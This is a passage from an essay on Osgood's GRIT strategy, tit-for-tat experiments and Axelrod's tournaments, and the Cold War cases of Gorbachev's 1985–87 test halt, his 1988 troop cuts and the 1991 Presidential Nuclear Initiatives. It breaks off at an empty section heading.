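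GRIT could do better than tit for tat with competitors because the player using it also explains their moves. Someone who expects trickery will not easily infer a friendly policy from moves alone, but can compare an announcement with the deed that follows. The later evidence is thin. In *Response of Cooperators and Competitors in a Simulated Arms-Race*, the psychologist Stone (1996) found that the cooperators and competitors among 40 participants responded equally cooperatively to GRIT. All 40 faced the same strategy, so the experiment could not show whether another one would have done as well. In a separate experiment with 120 players, GRIT combined with tit for tat did no better than GRIT alone.

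Lindskold reviewed the research in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1978 and found support for most of Osgood's steps. Announcing an intention to cooperate increased cooperation, repeated conciliatory acts built trust, and keeping equal power protected the initiator from exploitation. The research included his own experiments, which mostly tested GRIT as a package. A GRIT opponent announces, cooperates, retaliates and returns to cooperation. Neither tit for tat nor full cooperation combines all four, so a higher score for the package doesn't isolate the effect of each part.

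### Tit for tat and Axelrod's tournaments

Tit for tat is the main alternative to GRIT as a strategy for cooperation. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The player doesn't need to announce anything and makes no unilateral concessions after the first round.

The survey *Reciprocity in International Studies* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010) describes a 1971 experiment by Wilson, who thought that players trapped in mutual defection could escape only if someone occasionally declined to retaliate. He had pairs of male students play as teams against four programmed opponents. One followed tit for tat, one answered every defection with two, and two followed tit for tat but never defected more than two or three times in a row. Tit for tat drew the most cooperation, followed by the harsh strategy and then the two forgiving ones.

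In the same year, however, Bixenstine and Gaebelein found that slow reciprocity did better than immediate copying. Their opponent retaliated 60 percent of the time after a player's first defection, 80 percent after a second and always after a third, and was equally slow to return to cooperation. Pruitt and colleagues suggested that the delay gave players time to correct a mistake. Slow forgiveness also mattered, because a player whose opponent retaliates slowly but forgives at once can defect, cooperate once to be forgiven, and defect again.

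The political scientist Robert Axelrod suspected that students knew too little about the repeated prisoner's dilemma to show how best to play it. In 1980 he asked game theorists to submit computer programs and had each program play every other. One of the 15 programs moved at random. Tit for tat, which Anatol Rapoport had submitted, was the simplest entry and had the highest total score. The eight "nice" programs, those that were never first to defect (or at least not before the last few rounds), took the top eight places.

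Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, with 62 entries and a random player. The entrants knew why tit for tat had won and could design programs to beat it, but it won again. Tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. It came 24th in the second because some of the new programs exploited its delay in retaliating.

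The success of a strategy therefore depends on who else is playing. Cooperation also depends on how likely the players are to meet again. Take the test-ban payoffs again (3 each for cooperating, 2 each for defecting, 4 and 1 if only one defects), and suppose that after each round there is a probability *w* that another follows. Against tit for tat, always cooperating earns 3 / (1 − *w*) on average. Always defecting earns 4 once and then 2 a round:

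4 + 2*w* / (1 − *w*)

Cooperating is at least as good if *w* is one half or more. A government that expects to lose power soon, or that thinks one decisive advantage would end the contest, is like a player with a low *w*.

### How a mistake spreads, and how two gifts repair it

Axelrod's programs never made a move by mistake or misread the other's move. Governments sometimes do both, and Kennedy's false alarm about Soviet tests in June 1963 was a misreading. Game theorists call such errors noise, and noise is especially damaging to tit for tat.

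Consider two tit-for-tat players, A and B, who are both defecting, for whatever reason. Each copies the other, so they will keep defecting until one of them makes a mistake. If each player makes the wrong move 1 percent of the time, the chance that at least one errs in a given round is

1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02

so they wait about 50 rounds for an error. Even then they do not start cooperating. If A cooperates by accident, B copies that in the next round, but A copies B's earlier defection. After that they take turns at defecting. It takes another error, again after about 50 rounds, to end the alternation, and half the time that error returns them to mutual defection. On average they need about 200 rounds to reach full cooperation, and a later error will disrupt it again. Over a very long game, two tit-for-tat players with any noise at all earn an average of 2.5 points a round, the same as two players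 who toss coins.

A can do much better by acting deliberately. The table compares what happens when A makes one cooperative move and then goes back to copying, and when A makes two in a row.

| Round | One gift: A | One gift: B | Two gifts: A | Two gifts: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
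| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

With one gift, A defects in response to B's earlier defection in the same round that B cooperates in response to the gift. With two gifts, A ignores the earlier defection, so both cooperate from the second round on and A is exploited only once. Over ten rounds, A gets 20 points by continuing to defect, 25 with one gift and 28 with two.

Under Osgood's ninth rule, an initiator should continue for some time without a reply. Replies to friendly acts arrive late, so a government that stops after one step will return to hostility just as the other side begins to soften. The case for continuing is stronger against a rival that is slow to forgive. If the rival behaved like Bixenstine and Gaebelein's opponent, the initiator might have to accept three rounds of exploitation before the rival cooperated.

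If B always defects, the two gifts reduce A's total over the ten rounds from 20 points to 18. A therefore risks 2 points to gain 8, which is worth doing if A thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that B is a tit-for-tat player. But after the repair B ends up with 31 points to A's 28, so a government that cares mainly about staying ahead of its rival would see that as a loss.

Another remedy is for both players to forgive one defection in ten, at random, by cooperating instead of retaliating. They would then escape mutual defection in about 15 rounds instead of 200. Crescenzi and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which Wu and Axelrod reran the second tournament with 1 percent noise and a few added strategies. The forgiving strategy, called "generous" tit for tat, scored best. As the noise increased, or as successful strategies became more common over time, a "contrite" version overtook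 it. A contrite player who has defected by mistake accepts the other's retaliation without retaliating in turn.

Contrition requires a player to know that it was at fault, and rival governments seldom agree about who was at fault. Axelrod and the political scientist Robert Keohane argued in 1985 that détente between the superpowers collapsed partly because each concluded that the other was taking advantage of its restraint. If each side thinks it is being exploited, each will wait for the other to apologise.

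### Students and states

Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed the experiments, computer simulations, and studies of relations between countries. He found in both the laboratory and international studies that a policy of general reciprocity usually works, as long as someone makes unilateral cooperative moves to break out of mutual competition. Osgood recommended a similar combination but placed more weight on the unilateral moves.

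The experiments differ from an arms race in ways that mostly make cooperation easier. A student who is exploited loses only a few points or cents and doesn't have to answer to an army, voters or allies. Players can see each other's moves, know the payoffs, start the next round within a minute, and have no memory of an earlier war. The experiments also reveal little about how a rival interprets an ambiguous act, which is central to Osgood's method, because players only choose between two buttons.

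Other differences make cooperation harder in the laboratory than in diplomacy. Students who defect do not risk nuclear retaliation, so they lack the fear that restrains governments. They have only 30 rounds to overcome mistrust, while diplomats may have decades. They also cannot discuss the game freely, so they have fewer ways to explain themselves than Kennedy and Khrushchev had in their letters.

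The experiments are therefore better at testing whether a mechanism can work than at predicting how often it will. They show that people who expect to be cheated can respond to a consistent, announced policy of small cooperative acts, but not that a general staff would. Laboratory failures are more informative than successes, because if unconditional cooperation invites exploitation when only points are at stake, it is unlikely to do better when military superiority is.

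Even a cooperative reply is hard to interpret. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity*, a later theoretical article, describes a tension between getting cooperation now and building long-term trust. When one state strictly rewards cooperation and punishes defection, even a hostile rival has reason to cooperate, so its cooperation reveals little about what it wants. The competitors who responded to GRIT in 1983 may have come to trust their opponent, or they may have seen that cooperating was in their interest.

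### Counting what governments did

Researchers also tested Osgood's idea against the record of relations between states. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician, had provided a starting point in 1939 with a model in which each country's armaments depend on its own past level, its rival's level and its underlying hostility. In his model, a cut by one side leads to cuts by both under some conditions.

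Researchers could test such ideas once they began to code newspaper reports of international events, recording who did what to whom on a given date and giving each act a score. On the scale that the political scientist Joshua Goldstein published in 1992 for one of these collections, a military attack scores −10 and providing military aid scores +8.3. Adding up a month's scores gives a measure of how one country behaved towards another.

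The most ambitious of these studies, Goldstein and John Freeman's *Three-Way Street* (1990), used three such data sets to cover relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989. It measured each country's behaviour towards each of the other two separately, which gave six series of numbers.

Their method was vector autoregression, which predicts each series from the recent past of all six. For American behaviour towards the Soviet Union, the equation has this form:

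US behaviour to the USSR this month = constant + *a* × (past US behaviour to the USSR) + *b* × (past Soviet behaviour to the US) + *c* × (past behaviour involving China) + error

Each letter stands for a set of weights covering several past months. If *a* is large, American policy tends to continue as it was. If *b* is positive, the United States reciprocates, and if *b* is negative, it responds to hostility with concessions and to kindness with pressure. The *c* weights measure triangular response, as when Washington treats Moscow differently because of something China has done.

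They found both inertia and reciprocity in all three countries. None became more cooperative after hostile treatment, which counts against the view that only pressure made the Soviet Union give way. Triangular responses appeared only between the Soviet Union and China, which grew more hostile to each other as each one's relations with the United States improved. Over the forty years, relations among the three improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back".

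Both countries' behavior changed over the period these averages cover. In a separate 1991 article, Goldstein found that the United States reciprocated consistently at first and less consistently later, while the Soviet Union became more consistent. If so, Soviet replies were still fairly erratic when Kennedy made his pledge in June 1963. We cannot tell from averages for the whole Cold War how much of the Soviet response that summer was a reply to him.

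The reciprocity was also weak. In *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity* (1995), Goldstein used the results for the United States and China to build a formal model in which states return only part of what they receive. He concluded that partial reciprocity is "surprisingly effective" at making cooperation possible, provided governments care enough about the future.

### Testing strategies on the estimates

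Goldstein and Freeman also used their equations to compare strategies. The equations describe how each country tends to respond, so a researcher can replace one government's usual behaviour with a rule and calculate what the others would do. Goldstein and Freeman argue in the book for a strategy that combines cooperative initiatives with reciprocal replies.

A simplified calculation shows why initiatives have to last when inertia is strong and reciprocity is weak. Suppose a rival's behaviour this month is 0.6 times its own behaviour last month plus 0.3 times the initiator's, with both measured as departures from normal. If the initiator is 10 points friendlier than normal for only one month, the rival is 3 points friendlier the next month, then 1.8, then 1.1, and the effect soon disappears. If the initiator stays 10 points friendlier, the rival's improvement grows from 3 points to 4.8 to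 5.9 and approaches 7.5. An initiator that judged this policy after one month would see less than half of its eventual effect. The weights are invented, but any rival with a lot of inertia responds in this way.

Such simulations have a serious weakness because their equations describe how the three governments responded to each other's usual behaviour, and a government that noticed a real change of policy might respond differently. It might reciprocate more because it believed the change, or less because it expected the concessions to continue anyway. Goldstein and Freeman took up this objection in a 1991 article that compared reciprocity with explanations based on rational expectations, in which governments act on forecasts of each other's policy. They still thought reciprocity accounted for much of the three countries' behaviour.

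Sheen Rajmaira and Michael Ward examined the same three countries but found no evidence of short-term reciprocity, according to Crescenzi and colleagues' summary of their 1990 paper. Each government mostly continued what it had been doing. Relations between the superpowers returned to a normal level after a crisis or a friendly episode, and that level shifted slowly over the years. On this reading, the effects of a short series of gestures like that of 1963 would fade unless the gestures changed both sides' long-term expectations.

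The two results are closer than they seem, since Goldstein and Freeman also found strong inertia. The results differ on whether a friendly month has any measurable effect on the months after it. Either way, the practical advice is similar, because an initiator facing a rival with fixed habits has to keep going for a long time.

William Dixon found in 1986 that both superpowers tended to answer political acts with political acts, but that the United States often answered military or cultural acts with a different kind of act. This fits Osgood's advice to accept a reply in any form. Russell Leng found that the Soviet Union was more likely to respond in kind to peaceful American acts than to threats. But in his later study of military crises between many countries, states returned coercion more reliably than cooperation. Osgood's method would then be less likely to succeed in a crisis, because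 it relies on states returning cooperation.

The data mainly cover acts that newspapers reported, so they miss secret bargaining, such as the private exchanges of 1963. Coders also have to decide how many trade deals equal one troop movement, and different weights can give different results. Even if one country's acts clearly follow another's, that shows only that the later acts can be predicted from the earlier ones. If another event, such as a war or a change of leader, pushed both governments in the same direction but affected one sooner, the result could look like reciprocity.

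Goldstein and Freeman therefore also examined six cooperative initiatives one by one. Two were by the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai, in 1955 and 1957. The others were Johnson's goodwill gestures in October 1966, President Richard Nixon's visit to China in 1972, and two initiatives by the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who stopped his country's nuclear tests in the summer of 1985 without waiting for the United States to do the same. The six did not include Kennedy's speech.

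## Gorbachev's test halt and troop cuts, 1985–1988

Soviet replies came so quickly in June 1963 that Kennedy never had to follow Osgood's advice to keep going without a reply. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, faced that situation when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests for almost 19 months while the United States carried out more than 20. In December 1988 he announced a large cut in the Soviet armed forces.

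US–Soviet relations were already recovering when Gorbachev took office. In late 1983 Soviet negotiators had left the talks on medium-range and long-range missiles, and the fear of nuclear war had grown. New talks opened in Geneva in March 1985 but made little progress. On 10 June Gorbachev wrote to President Ronald Reagan proposing that both countries stop testing. Bidgood and Revill recount that Gorbachev later told Time he had wanted "to break the vicious circle" in arms control.

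### Nineteen months without a test

Gorbachev told Reagan about the halt in a private letter on 28 July 1985 and made it public the next day. It began on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and he extended it five times:

| Announced | The halt would last until |
|---|---|
| July 1985 | 1 January 1986, or longer if the United States also stopped |
| January 1986 | 31 March 1986 |
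| March 1986 | The first American test after 31 March |
| May 1986 | 6 August 1986 |
| August 1986 | 1 January 1987 |
| December 1986 | The first American test of 1987 |

The United States tested again in April 1986, and Moscow announced that it would end its halt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*. But the Soviet Union did not resume testing. A reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station on 26 April, and Gorbachev renewed the halt on 14 May in a speech about the accident.

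The longer the halt went unanswered, the harder it became to defend at home. FBIS (1986), the American government's service for monitoring foreign media, noted Gorbachev's unusual efforts in August 1986 to justify the extension to the Soviet public. On 8 December five senior officials, Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues (1986), proposed announcing that Soviet tests would resume after the first American test of 1987. Their draft resolution, in the Wilson Center (1986) translation, gave the Defence Ministry and a commission on military industry one week to submit plans for that year's tests. The United States tested in early February, and the Soviet Union resumed testing later that month.

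### Why the United States refused to join

Reagan argued that the Soviet Union was giving up very little. He told reporters in August 1985 that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a joint halt would keep the United States from catching up. NATO specialists also believed the Soviet Union had already carried out the tests it needed for two new missiles, the SS-24 and SS-25.

The Soviet halt may have moved tests to other months more than it reduced their number. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the Soviet Union set off 61 underground explosions from 1984 to 1987 and the United States 62. All the Soviet explosions took place in the roughly 29 months outside the halt, an average of about 2.1 a month, compared with 1.3 for the United States over the whole period. These figures also give little sign that the United States had fallen behind.

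Reagan had begun a build-up in 1981 that included the B-1 bomber, the MX missile and nuclear cruise missiles for submarines, while the Soviet weapons programme had slowed since the late 1970s. Some American officials suspected, with some reason, that Gorbachev's real target was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned defence against missiles. Bidgood and Revill cite a Soviet paper for the 1986 Reykjavik summit that explained how limits on testing could hold back American work on directed-energy weapons, such as lasers.

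Verification was another objection. In a statement on 19 December 1985, the White House cited the sudden Soviet tests of 1961 as a reason to distrust any moratorium (Reagan Library, 1985). Gorbachev had already tried to meet this concern in a letter to Reagan on 5 December, which according to Time offered to let American inspectors into the Soviet Union to settle suspicions of cheating if the United States joined the halt. This was a large change for a government that had long kept foreigners out of its military sites. The White House refused to link inspection to a halt, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites* reported. It wanted to work instead on verifying the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons and which the United States had not ratified.

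The Reagan administration was also accusing the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of that limit. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the administration misread the seismic data. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the strength of its seismic waves. The American formula relied on tests in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet sites weakens them less, so the formula made Soviet tests look too large. For an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska in 1965, it gave 300 kilotons. The government's scientific reviewers agreed in 1977 that the estimates needed correcting, but they adopted only about half the correction the data suggested. With the best estimate of the correction, the Soviet results look consistent with the limit.

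Reagan wanted to measure tests with a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and record how fast the shock wave crushes it. This works only at a test the host country has announced and opened to visitors, so it cannot detect a secret test, which is the main worry under a complete ban. A Pentagon official who left in 1988 said that colleagues who wanted to keep testing saw this limitation as an advantage. At a joint experiment that year, CORRTEX measured an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty's limit, while Soviet seismographs measured it at 140.

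Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the main obstacle was the wish to keep testing. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that wanted a ban, but Reagan's officials said much the same. "It is important for us to test," the White House spokesman Larry Speakes told reporters in January 1986, according to a press report in Papers Past. Reagan had decided the previous December that the country would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security, an objection that no Soviet offer of inspection could have answered.

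The way Gorbachev announced the halt also made it easy to dismiss. His letter came only a day before the public statement, so White House officials saw the halt as a "grandstand call". But they responded with a public offer of their own. Shortly before the Soviet announcement, Speakes told the press that Reagan had invited Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada, which he called "a unilateral step" with no conditions (Reagan Library, 1985). The Soviet news agency TASS called the invitation a distraction.

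### What the halt achieved

On 28 May 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. American scientists installed their first instruments near Semipalatinsk in July. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says that the permanent Soviet stations, with sensors in boreholes 300 feet deep, would be able to detect explosions as small as a few tons on the test site. The American government would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed American sites only if they also watched a nuclear test and a CORRTEX demonstration, and they declined.

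Members of Congress could cite the stations against the claim that nobody could verify a ban. On 8 August the House of Representatives voted to stop paying for all but the smallest tests for a year, the first time it had passed a binding moratorium. NRDC credited its project with persuading moderate members such as Les Aspin, though it had an interest in saying so. Congress dropped the measure in October, days before the Reykjavik summit.

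The halt also survived a false alarm much like the one of June 1963. On 1 August 1986 seismographs recorded a disturbance near the Soviet test site on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, where earthquakes are rare. Data from stations in the region were not enough to identify it, but data from more distant stations later showed that it was an earthquake, Smith reported in *Geosciences*.

American and Soviet experts met six times between July 1986 and July 1987 to discuss testing, and formal negotiations followed. Scientists from each country visited the other's test site in January 1988 and measured a test there later that year. In 1990 the two countries ratified the 1974 treaty and a companion agreement on peaceful explosions. These results were closer to what Reagan had wanted than to the complete ban Gorbachev had proposed. A Soviet official told van der Vink and Paine that after the halt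 failed, negotiators did not want to offend Washington because they needed its agreement on larger arms cuts.

### Why Kennedy got a reply and Gorbachev did not

Kennedy and Gorbachev both halted tests at a time when their own side lost little by stopping, but Gorbachev's halt was harder for his rival to match. Khrushchev could refrain from atmospheric tests and still test underground. Gorbachev's halt covered underground tests, the only kind either country still carried out, so Reagan would have had to interrupt his weapons programme halfway through to do the same.

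The leaders' beliefs about who was ahead also mattered. In 1963 both governments could expect to benefit from a partial ban. The Americans thought it would preserve their lead in underground testing, and the Soviet Union had just finished a large series of atmospheric tests. In 1985 Reagan believed that the Soviet Union had moved ahead and that a joint halt would make its lead permanent. Bidgood and Revill advise governments to try unilateral steps when the two sides are at similar stages of modernisation, but they base this advice on only three cases.

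Private letters had also prepared the ground for Kennedy's speech. Gorbachev had proposed a joint halt in June 1985 but had no sign that Reagan was interested.

The political scientist Alexander George thought the halt too conditional to count as GRIT. By its terms, its extension did depend on American restraint, but Kennedy's pledge was conditional too, and Gorbachev kept extending his halt after the United States had repeatedly failed to meet the condition. That came closer to Osgood's ninth rule, on continuing without a reply, than anything Kennedy did. Pressure on the United States to reciprocate grew in Congress and among the public in allied countries, but not enough to change Reagan's policy.

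### The cuts of December 1988

In his *Speech to the United Nations* (1988), Gorbachev announced on 7 December that the Soviet Union would reduce its armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth of the total, within two years "on a unilateral basis". Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband by 1991. In all, 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 tanks would leave those countries. Together with cuts in the European part of the Soviet Union, the reductions would come to 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft.

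According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, the cuts would remove more than 40 percent of the Soviet tank divisions in Eastern Europe but only about 10 percent of the troops. The departing forces, which included units trained to cross rivers under fire, were the ones NATO feared most because it would have had to stop them in a Soviet surprise attack.

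Gorbachev had decided on the cuts only in late October. His advisers had discussed mutual cuts all summer, but Washington was busy with an election. On 3 November he told the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, that the cuts would be unilateral, but did not give the figures. *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2008) includes notes of the meeting and American documents from the same weeks.

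Western governments found the cuts harder to dismiss than the test halt. They did not have to do anything in return, they could watch the tanks leave, and the Soviet Union could not quickly rebuild a division it had disbanded. The offer also went against American analysts' expectations. In a secret estimate that November, they judged that Moscow would prefer to trade cuts with NATO and might pass off a reorganisation of its army as a reduction. Douglas MacEachin, who led the CIA's Soviet analysis, was briefing senators as Gorbachev began to speak, and told them that a story about very large cuts was "totally unfounded".

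Sceptics still had some good arguments. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* noted that the Soviet Union would still have more than twice as many people under arms as the United States, and that it was running short of recruits anyway. It also asked whether the cuts would fall on combat units or construction brigades. The Los Angeles Times (1988) warned that the promise would affect Western defence budgets at once, but the Soviet troops would leave only later. Eisenstein (1989), in *Arms control and disarmament*, feared the promise would lead to calls to remove nuclear weapons from Western Europe.

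American reactions varied widely. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan called the speech "the most astounding statement of surrender in the history of ideological struggle", while the retired NATO commander Andrew Goodpaster considered the cuts the most significant step since the alliance began. When Gorbachev met Reagan and President-elect George H. W. Bush that day, Reagan said it all sounded good to him, and Bush asked for "a little time to review the issues". Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later called the speech "largely rhetorical" and said he had opposed an early summit because good feelings might weaken Western resolve.

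James Thomson of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told a Senate committee that a treaty on NATO's terms now seemed possible (*Implications of the Gorbachev Force Cuts*, 1989). In May 1989 Bush proposed equal limits on American and Soviet troops stationed in Europe, and the two alliances signed a treaty limiting conventional forces in November 1990. Savranskaya and Blanton argue that Bush's caution lost at least a year in which deep nuclear cuts were possible. But Bush was new in office and had just seen his intelligence agency proved wrong, so he had some reason to wait until Soviet tanks began to leave.

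### Whether GRIT helped end the Cold War

Goldstein and Freeman called Gorbachev's policy a "super-version" of GRIT, and they credited the test halt with improving the Soviet image among Americans, allied publics and a few of Reagan's officials. Collins (1998), in *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War*, concluded that persisting with the halt "did begin to dismantle Western suspicion and distrust of Soviet motives". In RAND's *Gorbachev and GRIT*, Richard Bitzinger questioned whether the strategy had worked for Gorbachev, since arms control might have succeeded despite the unilateral steps.

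There is better evidence for GRIT-like thinking in Moscow in the 1980s than in Kennedy's White House. Snyder (1988) found that Gorbachev and his aides thought that America was innately hostile but that Soviet restraint and concessions could make it less aggressive. This is close to Osgood's reasoning, whether or not they had read him.

*Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying* (Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff, 1993) tested the competing explanations statistically, using scores of Soviet behaviour towards the United States for each month from 1948 to 1989. The scores jumped when Gorbachev took over and seldom fell below zero afterwards. The 21 Soviet initiatives listed in the study, including the test halt and the 1988 cuts, had no measurable effect beyond that jump.

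This result is weak evidence against GRIT. The test measured Soviet behaviour, but Osgood's method is meant to change the other side's behaviour. It also counted each initiative only in the months when it was announced, although Osgood expected the effects to build slowly. The jump is also hard to interpret, because a starting date of December 1984, three months before Gorbachev took office, fitted the data almost as well.

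Economic weakness is the simplest rival explanation. Gorbachev told the Politburo in November 1988 that "we spend over twice as much as the US on military needs", and that publishing the figures would ruin his foreign policy. MacEachin had predicted that Gorbachev would have to reduce the military's share of resources, but he did not believe that large cuts were coming, so he could not judge from the economic problem alone how far Gorbachev would go. Bertram (1988), in *Gorbachev demonstrated weakness strength*, saw the cuts as a sign of both a weak economy and a politically strong leader.

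Others credit Western pressure. Bush said in 1992 that "peace through strength" had worked, and the historian John Lewis Gaddis took a similar view. After the United States deployed new missiles in Europe, the Soviet Union agreed to return to arms talks, before Gorbachev took power. Schneider and colleagues also found a stronger link between American and Soviet behaviour under Reagan than under Presidents Johnson, Nixon, Ford or Carter, but they could not show that one caused the other. According to Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Gorbachev and two of his advisers denied that American military power had intimidated them. Bush, Gorbachev and the advisers all had obvious reasons to say what they did.

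The results favoured the United States. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), an article on the nuclear arms talks, argues that the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons followed Washington's idea of a stable balance and prepared the way for American military primacy. The cuts also hurt Gorbachev at home. In November 1988 his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev urged him to arrange housing for the many officers whom the cuts would force into early retirement, but the government never fully did so. Savranskaya and Blanton link the officers' frustration to the attempted coup against Gorbachev in August 1991.

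## Parallel cuts and pledges without a treaty, 1991–2022

The coup against Gorbachev collapsed on 21 August 1991, two days after it began, and the Soviet government never recovered its authority. American officials worried less about a Soviet attack than about who would control the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons if it broke up. On 27 September President Bush announced that the United States would scrap or withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and he asked Gorbachev to do the same. Gorbachev answered eight days later. The pledges that the two governments made that autumn and in January 1992 are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

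Most of the pledges concerned tactical weapons, such as nuclear artillery shells, land mines, depth bombs and warheads for short-range missiles. These weapons are smaller and easier to move than the warheads on intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet army had spread them across several republics. Nobody outside the Soviet Union knew how many it had. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* gives estimates from 12,000 to nearly 21,700, compared with almost 5,000 American ones deployed overseas. No arms control agreement between the two countries had limited these weapons, and none has since, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons*.

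### Eight days in 1991

Bush ordered the destruction of every American nuclear artillery shell and short-range missile warhead. He also ordered the Navy to remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships, attack submarines and land-based aircraft. NATO had planned to negotiate with the Soviet Union over nuclear artillery, but Bush said that opening talks would "only perpetuate these systems" while the diplomats argued (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991). The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which limited long-range weapons and which he and Gorbachev had signed in July, had taken almost a decade.

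The White House told Gorbachev about Bush's speech only hours beforehand. Gorbachev was cautious but positive, and let Bush say publicly that he expected a good reply. Koch (2018) writes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that an American team flew to Moscow on 5 October to argue for a Soviet response. Shortly after it landed, the Foreign Ministry gave the team's leader a copy of the speech Gorbachev would deliver that evening, which accepted most of what Bush had asked for.

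By January the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Russia had taken over its commitments. Bush announced further cuts on 28 January 1992, this time only in long-range weapons, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, replied the next day. The main pledges were these:

| Weapons | Bush, September 1991 | Gorbachev, October 1991 | Yeltsin, January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all | Destroy all | Confirms, and ends production |
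| Nuclear land mines | None left | Destroy all | Confirms, and ends production |
| Air-defence warheads | None left | Put in central storage, destroy a "portion" | Destroy half |
| Tactical weapons of the navy | Withdraw all, destroy many | Withdraw all, destroy some | Destroy a third of those at sea |
| Bombs for other tactical aircraft | Keep some in Europe | Store them if the United States does too | Destroy half |
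| Long-range bombers and missiles | All bombers and 450 missiles off alert | All bombers and 503 missiles off alert | End production of two bombers and of long-range cruise missiles |

Both sides gave up very little in some of these steps. Earlier in September the Senate had voted against paying for two mobile missiles and a new missile for bombers, and Bush cancelled all three. He also took 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* (2011), but they were already due for scrapping under START. An American paper of 31 October 1991, in The Black Vault's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*, found that the 503 Soviet missiles included some already deactivated. Gorbachev also promised to cut long-range warheads to 5,000, which was 1,000 below the START ceiling, but Koch thinks the Soviet Union could not have sustained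 the higher number anyway.

The cuts also did not end the nuclear threat. The day after Bush's speech, the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended* reported that a single Trident submarine, a type he had not cut, could still destroy the 50 largest Soviet cities within half an hour of launch.

The tactical cuts were much larger. The United States removed about 1,000 artillery rounds and 700 missile warheads from Europe and destroyed them, along with another 400 warheads at home. It also destroyed about half of the navy's tactical nuclear weapons. According to the Center for History and New Media, the CIA estimated in November 1991 that Gorbachev's pledges would eliminate almost 75 percent of the Soviet Union's tactical warheads if he carried them out, but it doubted that he could.

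### Why speed mattered

On 2 July, nine months after his speech, Bush (1992) reported in *Statement on the United States Nuclear Weapons Initiative* that every planned American withdrawal was complete. START, by contrast, did not enter into force until December 1994, and it then gave each side seven years to make its cuts.

Even if negotiations on a tactical weapons treaty had begun in September 1991, the treaty would have come too late, because the Soviet Union dissolved less than three months after Gorbachev's reply. On 21 December Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to return all the tactical warheads on their territory to Russia by 1 July 1992, and they did. Koch argues that the pledges helped bring this about, because a newly independent republic might refuse to hand over weapons that would enlarge Russia's arsenal, but would be more willing if Russia was going to destroy them and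 the United States was making similar cuts.

Destroying the weapons took much longer than collecting them. *Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary* includes a Soviet timetable that ran to 2000 for artillery and missile warheads, and the United States did not finish destroying its own weapons until 2003. The American stockpile still fell from 21,392 warheads in December 1990 to 10,979 four years later, which Koch calls the steepest cut in the country's history. She credits the initiatives with most of it. But ground-launched warheads account for only about a fifth of the fall, and the rest includes older weapons that the United States would have retired anyway.

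### Was this GRIT?

Bidgood, who had suggested that Kennedy used GRIT, also says Bush practised it. Bush's approach matched Osgood's advice in some ways: he carried out his steps without waiting for a reply, kept a strong deterrent, and said he would closely watch how Moscow responded. But contrary to that advice, he began with a very large step, gave almost no notice, and told the Soviet Union weapon by weapon what he wanted in return.

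A more basic difference is that the two sides no longer needed help to start talking. Bush and Gorbachev had signed a major treaty two months earlier, and the Warsaw Pact had dissolved. The initiatives are therefore weak evidence on whether unilateral steps can create trust, but much better evidence that governments that already want the same cuts can make them faster without a treaty.

Bush may also have been the one reciprocating. The National Security Archive (2016) judged that he had taken up proposals Gorbachev had made years before. If so, his September 1991 announcement was partly a late answer to the Soviet concessions of the 1980s, and the eight-day exchange was the end of a much longer one. Gorbachev also had a financial reason to reply quickly. History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016) describes internal Soviet estimates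 of how much money the cuts would save.

### What nobody could check

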